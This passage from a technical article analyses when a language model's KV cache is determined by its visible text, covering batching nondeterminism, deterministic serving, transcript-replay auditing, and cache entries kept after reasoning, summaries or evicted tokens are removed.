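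Once two runs emit different tokens, the text shows the difference, just as it does after random sampling. But a rounding error, unlike a sampler's random number, enters the network's computation, so it can change the cache while the texts are still identical. In the Feynman runs, the first 102 tokens were the same, but their cached values probably already differed in the last digits.

Xin and colleagues ran all 1,319 test problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with greedy decoding at three levels of server load. Qwen3-30B-A3B's written solution changed on 790 problems and its final answer on 33. Llama-3.1-70B's solution changed on 484 and its final answer on 16. Each model's accuracy varied by no more than about 0.3 percentage points, so the changes must have helped about as often as they hurt.

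### What determinism costs

Thinking Machines Lab dealt with the problem by writing batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. The kernels are slower because an order that suits a large batch leaves part of the chip idle with a small one. In a test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with a first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel.

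vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source serving programs, now have deterministic modes, but these are off by default. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one deterministic request joined ten ordinary ones, the server's total output fell by 56%, because the whole batch had to use the slower deterministic kernels. The paper suggests this slowdown may be why deterministic serving was still used mostly for debugging and verification in January 2026.

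Newer methods have reduced the slowdown. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels but run prefill on each prompt separately and pad every decoding batch to the same size. This gave 15–324% more throughput than batch-invariant kernels. Xin and colleagues' system still selects among fast kernels, but the batch no longer influences the selection. On average, the system's median latency was within 12% of the standard software's, and it was 2.4 to 5.7 times as fast as the built-in deterministic modes.

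Both methods guarantee the same output only on the same hardware with the same settings. Users of a commercial model therefore can't assume it is deterministic, even at temperature zero. Running a model alone on one's own machine avoids the batching problem, and *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that such a model repeated its output exactly when the seed was fixed.

### With and without the cache in 16-bit arithmetic

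Generating text with the cache and recomputing the whole text at every step are different execution paths. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, compared them on the same GPU. They ran LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B on 700 GSM8K problems in FP16, a 16-bit number format. With five random seeds and three ways of choosing tokens, there were 31,500 pairs of runs. The two runs in every pair produced different text, even with greedy decoding.

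A smaller experiment repeated the comparison in 32-bit arithmetic, with 600 problems per model and 32 generated tokens each. The table shows the KL divergence between the cached and uncached next-token distributions, and how often the chosen token differed.

| Model | KL, 16-bit | Flips, 16-bit | KL, 32-bit | Flips, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.113 | 1.15% | 0.000000028 | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.122 | 1.14% | 0.000000025 | 0% |
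| Gemma-2-2B | 0.112 | 1.03% | 0.000000028 | 0% |

This is good evidence that rounding causes these flips, since they disappear when the chip keeps more digits.

The claim that every pair of texts differs is less convincing. If about 1.15% of tokens flip independently, roughly 23% of 128-token answers should be identical. In the main experiment, most of the flips occurred at the first generated token, and the average KL divergence was between 10.7 and 12.8, about a hundred times as large as in the smaller experiment. Some of that divergence may not come from rounding, because once two runs have picked different tokens, they are continuing different texts and their predictions will differ anyway.

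The same problem probably affects the measurements inside the network. Chodavarapu and Xu compared the residual streams of the two runs at an early decoding step. The distance between them jumped from 3.45 at layer 0 to 362 at layer 1 in LLaMA-2-7B, and from 26 to 902 in Mistral. In Gemma, it stayed between 1.0 and 1.4 in all 26 layers. They attribute Mistral's large drift to the fact that four query heads share each key and value, so any rounding error spreads to all four. But LLaMA-2-7B's query heads don't share keys and values, and its relative jump was three times as large as Mistral's.

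Mistral's two residual streams were also almost unrelated at layer 0, with a cosine similarity of 0.015, where 1 means the same direction. Chodavarapu and Xu put the typical rounding error of a single attention sum at 0.036%. An error that small could hardly make the streams differ this much so early, but feeding the two runs different tokens easily could.

The accuracy figures also suggest that something besides rounding differed between the runs. The models did better with the cache in eight of nine conditions, scoring 1.9–6.6% with it and 1.1–2.1% without. Chodavarapu and Xu take this as a sign that rounding pushes the output in a consistent direction. But it isn't obvious why rounding would favour correct answers, and it didn't in Xin and colleagues' load test. A fault in the code for the uncached runs would explain the pattern more simply.

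### Why exact reconstruction still holds

These flips are consistent with the zero error that Qasim and colleagues found when they recomputed keys and values from the residual stream, because that test used the same residual vectors and a single execution path. The error was zero even in 16-bit formats, as expected from their proof, which covers any number format as long as the order of operations stays the same. Chodavarapu and Xu compared $f(x, e_1)$ with $f(x, e_2)$, where the residual vectors can differ.

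In Qasim and colleagues' generation test, which did compare different paths, each of six models produced the same 30 tokens with the cache as without it. If each token had an independent 1.1% chance of flipping, all 180 would match about 14% of the time. The perfect match weakly suggests that flips were rarer in their setup, but it doesn't conflict with the other study.

### Does the error live in the cache?

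Chodavarapu and Xu argue that the cache carries the error. They copied the residual stream from the cached run into the uncached run at the first decoding step, first one layer at a time and then in all layers. They reasoned that this should bring the two runs closer together if the residual stream carried the error. Neither version did, and replacing all layers widened the gap by 3–5% on average. They concede that their argument is by elimination and that replacing cache entries directly would be a better test.

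The experiment can't support even that much. In the uncached run, the software recomputes the whole text at every step, so an edit made during one step is gone by the next. During the edited step, replacing the last layer's output must reproduce the cached run's distribution, because only the conversion to token scores comes after that layer. The growing gap must therefore come from later steps, after the edit had disappeared, or from a mistake in the code.

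The cache preserves rounding errors in the sense that a stored key keeps the rounding from when the model computed it, while an uncached run recomputes the key at each step. But the error enters the cache from the residual stream and returns to the residual stream whenever a later token reads the key, so it isn't specific to either one.

### When other users' words matter

So far, other users' requests have mattered only through their number and length. In some designs, their content could matter too.

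Many large models are mixture-of-experts models. Instead of one MLP per layer, they have many, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Some designs limit how many tokens an expert can process from each batch. If an expert has room for two tokens and the router picks it for three, the software has to drop the third token or send it to a different expert, which changes that token's residual stream and its keys and values in the layers above. The cache would then depend on other people's text in the same batch, even in exact arithmetic.

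Karvonen and colleagues list such limits as a possible source of variation, but several widely used open models don't seem to be affected. Zhao and colleagues got identical outputs from Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3, both mixture-of-experts models, whatever other requests were running. Xin and colleagues found the same for Qwen3-30B-A3B. If an expert had regularly run out of room, the outputs in these tests should have varied. We can't tell from these results how companies serve closed models on their own software.

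The content of other users' requests can also affect rounding. Some servers save time by converting numbers to an 8-bit format, using a scale that depends on the largest number in the batch. If another user's token produces an unusually large number, everyone else's numbers are rounded more coarsely. Xin and colleagues note that batch-invariant serving in this format needs a fixed scale or a separate one for each token.

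### Replaying a transcript

An auditor who rebuilds the cache from a transcript usually follows a different execution path from the original run. Karvonen and colleagues measured how much this matters. In their method, the provider and the auditor agree on a random seed. To choose each token, the sampler takes the model's score for every token in the vocabulary, adds a random number fixed by the seed, and picks the token with the highest total. The auditor runs the whole transcript through the model in one prefill pass, adds the same random numbers, and checks whether the same token has the highest total at each position.

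More than 98% of tokens matched. For the rest, the auditor recorded the margin by which the provider's token fell short of the auditor's. About 1% of tokens exceeded the margins below, where 0.00 means that at least 99% of tokens matched or fell short by almost nothing.

| What differed from the auditor's setup | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Only prefill versus decoding | 0.00 | 0.00 |
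| Type of GPU | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Serving software | 0.00 | 2.26 |
| Cache stored in 8 bits | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 1.04 | 1.35 |
| Random seed | 5.58 | 4.27 |

For Llama, harmless differences were much smaller than those caused by a cheaper version of the model. For Qwen, changing the serving software had a larger effect than storing the cache in 8 bits. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, so when the router scores two experts almost equally, rounding may sometimes send a token to a different expert. The type of GPU can't fully explain Qwen's figure of 0.61, because the figure was only 0.10 when four GPUs of the same type shared the work.

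Larger mismatches may mean that the auditor doesn't have the right tokens. Karvonen and colleagues tested five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B, and three diverged noticeably from the reference. Two of them were using an older conversation template with a different system prompt, which probably explains much of the gap. The model processed that system prompt even though the user never typed it.

The exact numbers agree much less often than the tokens. In a training setup for Llama-3.1-8B, Xin and colleagues generated text with standard software and recomputed the probability of each token with a separate program. Only 1.0–47.7% of the probabilities matched bit for bit. When both programs used the same kernels and fixed settings, every probability matched, even though one program decoded the text token by token and the other processed it all at once. An auditor with such a setup can treat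 any difference as an error, while other auditors have to decide how much difference to tolerate.

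## When text is removed but cached entries stay

An auditor who replays a transcript needs every token the model processed, but software often removes some of them. Chat products discard old reasoning, and long conversations give way to summaries. The cache $C$ is a function of the processed tokens $x$. Whether the visible text $v$ still determines it depends on what happens to the cache when the text goes. If the software keeps entries that it computed from the removed tokens, then

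$$H(C \mid x) = 0 \qquad H(C \mid v) = I(C; x \mid v) \le H(x \mid v)$$

The cache can then hold information that the visible text lacks, but all of it is about the removed text.

### Deleting the 7

In the running-mean model, the text 7, 5, 9 leaves the cached means 7, 6 and 7. Suppose the software deletes the first token and its mean but keeps the other two entries. The visible text is now 5, 9, and the cache holds 6 and 7. Rebuilding the cache from the visible text would give 5 and 7 instead. The kept 6 and the visible 5 together reveal the deleted number:

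$$2 \times 6 - 5 = 7$$

If the deleted number was equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9, a reader who has only the visible text has 3.32 bits of uncertainty about it, and a reader who also has the cache has none. When more than one number is deleted, the cache may be enough to recover only some information about them. For example, the text 7, 3, 5, 9 has the running means 7, 5, 5 and 6. If the software deletes the 7 and the 3, a reader can work out from the last two means that the deleted numbers added up to 10, but not what each number was.

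In a real transformer, deleting a span also leaves the earlier cache entries valid, but the later ones are "contaminated by the erased span" (*KVEraser*, 2026). Correcting them exactly requires rerunning the model on everything after the span. To remove one sentence near the start of a 50,000-token conversation, the server has to reprocess nearly the whole conversation.

Preventing later tokens from attending to the deleted span takes less computation, but according to *Memory as a cache* (2026), it doesn't produce the state of a model that never read the span. The paper proposes a separate memory that allows exact deletion. In all 40 settings tested on pretrained models, deleting the block that contained a planted fact reduced retrieval to the rate for facts that were never planted.

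### Reasoning dropped between turns

Most chat software avoids the problem by rebuilding the prompt from text at each turn. *SwiftCache* (2026) describes a multi-turn conversation as independent requests, each containing the text of the earlier conversation and the user's new message. To save computation, the server reuses cached entries for any prefix the new prompt shares with an old one.

*Building py-kvcache* (2026) explains how the serving program vLLM finds that prefix. vLLM divides the tokens into blocks and gives each block a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the block's tokens and the previous block's hash. It then looks up the blocks in order and stops at the first mismatch. The server therefore reuses an entry only if its token and every token before it are unchanged. Rebuilding such an entry would give the same result, apart from rounding.

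Suppose each cache block holds 16 tokens, and the model answers a 160-token prompt with 320 tokens of reasoning and a 48-token reply. If the product drops the reasoning before the next turn, the server can reuse the prompt's ten blocks. The eleventh block no longer matches, so the model processes its own reply again without the reasoning in front of it. A secret word that it chose in the reasoning and never mentioned in the reply is then gone from both the text and the cache.

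While the model is writing the reply, any hidden reasoning is in its context, so the cache depends on tokens that the provider has but the user doesn't.

Widely used serving programs mainly reuse exact prefixes, according to *KV-Repurpose* (2026). Anthropic's prompt cache appears to work the same way. *Knowledge-Centric Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the cache's lookup key is a hash of the content up to a marker, so changing one byte of that content makes the stored entry unusable.

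Some research systems keep cache entries after their context is removed. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (2026) describes one of them, LAG, which stores only the cache of the model's final response from an earlier interaction. If the model computed those entries with its reasoning in context, they can hold results that the response doesn't mention.

A log can also contain more than the model has in context. With *Contexture* (2026), the program that runs an agent keeps the full history and resends it with every request, but a filter removes some spans before the model receives the prompt. The server then applies ordinary prefix caching to the shortened prompt. An auditor who rebuilt the cache from the agent's log would include text that the model hadn't read in that request.

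### Summaries that keep their cache

When a conversation outgrows the context window, the software can have the model summarise it and start again from the summary. If the software passes on only the text, the model processes the summary afresh, and the summary determines the new cache. But the model first computed entries for the summary while writing it, with the whole conversation in its context. Penaloza and colleagues have demonstrated a system that keeps those entries, according to *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV Cache* (2026).

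In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes. They trained models to divide their reasoning into blocks and write a short summary after each one. In the training data, a block averages about 1,150 tokens and a summary 194. Once a summary is complete, the software deletes the block's cache entries and keeps the summary's.

The same trained version of Qwen3-8B attempted the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME in two modes. In the normal mode, it kept the summaries' original cache entries and solved 66.1% of the problems. In the other, the software discarded the cache after each summary and rebuilt it from the prompt and the summaries alone. Rebuilding left the wording of each summary unchanged, but accuracy fell to 50.8%.

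The first figure comes from 64 attempts per problem and the second from only 8, but the sampling error on the second figure's 240 attempts is about three percentage points, far too little to explain the gap. A better objection is that the model was trained with the original entries in place, so it never had to learn to write summaries that were sufficient alone. Kontonis and colleagues mention other systems, such as InftyThink, that train models to continue from text alone. Such a model might lose less, so the 15 points measure only how much this model relies on the kept entries.

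To find out what the entries hold, they inserted a random five-digit passcode into the second block of a reasoning trace. They then trained a probe to read its digits from the cache entries of three summaries:

| Summary probed | Could it attend to the passcode? | Digits correct, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| First | No, it came before the passcode | about 10%, chance level |
| Second | Yes | 65.2% |
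| Third | No, the block was already gone | 26.7% |

The summaries' wording had nothing to do with the passcode, so a reader of the visible text has $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits of uncertainty about it. If a probe gets a fraction $a$ of the digits right, the entries carry, per digit, at least

$$a \log_2 \frac{a}{0.1} + (1-a) \log_2 \frac{1-a}{0.9} \text{ bits}$$

For all five digits, this comes to at least 6.4 bits in the second summary's entries and 0.8 bits in the third's. The passcode could reach the third summary only through the second's cached entries. Accuracy in reading the digits from the third summary's entries was close to chance at the fourth layer (10.8%) and highest at the last (26.5%), as expected if information moves up through the layers as it passes from one position to the next.

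A random passcode doesn't help with a maths problem, so the probe shows only that deleted content can persist in the cache. Accuracy falls when the cache is rebuilt, which is evidence that the model uses some of the content that persists.

### Rolling windows

Some software drops the oldest messages as new ones arrive. This changes the first block of the prompt, so a server with ordinary prefix caching has to rebuild the whole cache. A server can instead keep the later entries and rotate their keys to the new positions. *Stateful KV Cache Management for LLMs* (2025) tests policies that carry the cache from turn to turn and trim it above a limit, for example by evicting the oldest entries. The remaining entries were computed while the dropped messages were still in context.

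Informal experiments in April 2026 compared kept and rebuilt cache entries in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. Removing up to 20 tokens from the start of an 87-token prompt barely changed the values for the remaining tokens. The keys changed more, almost entirely because of the rotation that encodes position. Yet when the 14-billion-parameter model continued from the kept entries, its text soon became repetitive.

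The loss of the first tokens may be the cause. Many attention heads direct much of their attention to these tokens when nothing else is relevant, so eviction methods based on a sliding window usually keep a few of these "sink" tokens. The experimenter found several bugs, so the results are tentative. The kept entries could still hold extra information despite a high average similarity, because a small difference in a few numbers would be enough to store a passcode.

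Sliding-window layers also lose old entries, but the text stays in the context, so rebuilding the cache with the same window gives the same result. With Gemma 3-4B, the last 1,024 tokens alone aren't enough to rebuild it, because earlier tokens have influenced the remaining entries.

### Evicted entries

Servers short of memory can also delete individual cache entries and leave the text alone. NVIDIA's *KV Cache Compression and Its Infra Problems* explains two common ways to choose which entries to delete. H2O adds up the attention each entry has received so far and deletes the lowest-scoring one at each step. SnapKV scores the entries once, at the end of prefill, by the attention they receive from the last part of the prompt.

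Later tokens then divide all their attention among the entries that remain. Li, Li and Lan (2026), in *MOMENTKV*, work out the resulting error for one attention head. Let $f_R$ be the head's output from the retained entries alone, $f_E$ its output from the evicted ones alone, and $w_E$ the share of attention that the evicted ones would have received. The full output $f$ is a weighted average of the two, so

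$$f - f_R = w_E \, (f_E - f_R)$$

With 128 of 4,096 entries kept on LLaMA-3-8B, the evicted entries would have received less than 8% of the attention on average. The output was still off by more than 20%, because $f_E$ and $f_R$ pointed in almost unrelated directions. The paper's method estimates $f_E$ from a few running sums over the evicted keys and values.

The paper states that in other methods, evicted entries "leave no trace in subsequent operations". *Cache What Lasts* (Bui, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) similarly states that a dropped token "cannot influence any future prediction". Both are right that no later token can read the deleted entry directly, but other entries may already contain something computed from it, as the 6 does after the 7 has gone. In Li's order-status experiments, transplanting the eight most influential positions after the status field carried over 74–79% of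 the decision, while transplanting eight random ones carried over at most 3.5%. Evicting the status field after prefill would therefore probably not change the decision.

Such leftovers are not always enough to keep the output the same. Qasim and colleagues tested five eviction methods on two small Qwen models with a context of 512 tokens. Each model generated 50 tokens for each of five prompts by greedy decoding, and only 5–28% of the tokens matched those from the full cache. Even the setting that kept the most entries, 384, matched at most 28%.

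Token match is a harsh measure because a text that diverges early can be just as good. The result also varied between models. In a separate test that kept only the last 256 entries, Qwen2.5-0.5B matched 88% of tokens and SmolLM2-135M matched 34%.

Accuracy on reasoning tasks depends heavily on which cache entries are removed. Bannihatti Kumar, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Prompt KV Cache*, investigate where a prompt's entries stop being needed. *Random Attention* (2026) suggests caution about discarding them in reasoning models, because making SnapKV keep the whole prompt raised its score by up to 22.5 points on GPQA-D, a set of difficult science questions. With the prompt protected, evicting random parts of the written reasoning worked about as well on Phi-4-reasoning as ranking the parts to choose which to evict. The paper's explanation is that the prompt states the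 problem only once, whereas the reasoning presumably repeats much of its content.

Eviction leaves the text in place, so an auditor can rebuild the cache, but an ordinary prefill won't reproduce it. The model computed later entries without access to the evicted ones, so the auditor has to repeat the same evictions at the same steps. This works if a fixed rule chose the evictions. In *Neural Garbage Collection*, Li, Hamid and colleagues (2026) instead train a model to choose them, sampling each eviction from the model as if it were a token. These choices don't appear in the text, so two runs with identical transcripts could have different caches, and the auditor would need a log of the evictions.

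### Caches that no text describes

Some systems compress reasoning into the cache without writing a summary. After each block of 512 generated tokens, *AbridgeKV* (2026) has the model process a fixed set of learned "pause" tokens, often called gist tokens in related work, then deletes the block's cache entries and keeps those of the pause tokens. *HybridThinker* (2026) does much the same after each step of reasoning, but keeps the step's original entries for a few more steps. Like filler dots, the pause tokens are the same every time, so everything that survives from the block is in their cache entries. Someone who saved the deleted reasoning could recompute those entries, but a reader of the remaining text would find only the same meaningless tokens for each block. Kontonis and colleagues see this as a drawback of the approach.

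A cache can also hold less information than a rebuild would give. Some retrieval systems compute the entries for each document separately and join them later. If the running-mean model processed the 9 on its own, its cached mean is 9. Splicing that entry in after the entries for 7 and 5 gives 7, 6, 9, whereas a rebuild gives 7, 6, 7. In Li's tests with instructions for an agent, spliced and rebuilt caches led to similar token scores in twelve models, with cosine similarities between 0.90 and 0.999. Li calls this indistinguishable from a full recomputation, which overstates the similarity at the lower end of that range.

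Some cache entries are trained instead of being computed from tokens. In prefix tuning, gradient descent sets the keys and values of a few extra positions until the model does a task well. Cartridges use a similarly trained cache in place of a long document. Anyone with the weights can usually tell that no text produced such entries, because the first-layer values won't match any token in the vocabulary. Reproducing them requires the saved file or the whole training procedure, so in practice they are more like additional weights than a record of something the model read.

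If one model's cache is converted for use in another, the text may still determine the converted cache, but rebuilding it from the text requires the first model's weights and the conversion method, not just the second model's weights.

The table assumes fixed weights and exact arithmetic. Visible text means the text still in the context, except in the second row.

| Case | What determines the cache | Is the visible text enough to rebuild it? |
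|---|---|---|
| Full text still in context | The text | Yes |
| Reasoning in context but hidden from the user | The text and the reasoning | Not for the user |
| Reasoning or old messages dropped, cache rebuilt | The remaining text | Yes |
| Reasoning or old messages dropped, later entries kept | All processed tokens | No |
| New start from a summary's text | The summary | Yes |
| Summary's original entries kept | The summary and what it summarises | No |
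| Sliding-window layers | The text and the window size | Yes |
| Entries evicted by a fixed rule | The text and the rule | Yes, with the rule |
| Entries evicted by random choice | The text and the choices | No |
| Reasoning replaced by gist tokens | The gist tokens and the deleted reasoning | No |
| Documents processed separately, then joined | The text and the points where it was joined | Yes, with those points |
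| Trained prefix or Cartridge | The training procedure and its data | No |
| Cache converted from another model | The text, the other model and the conversion | Only with both of the latter |
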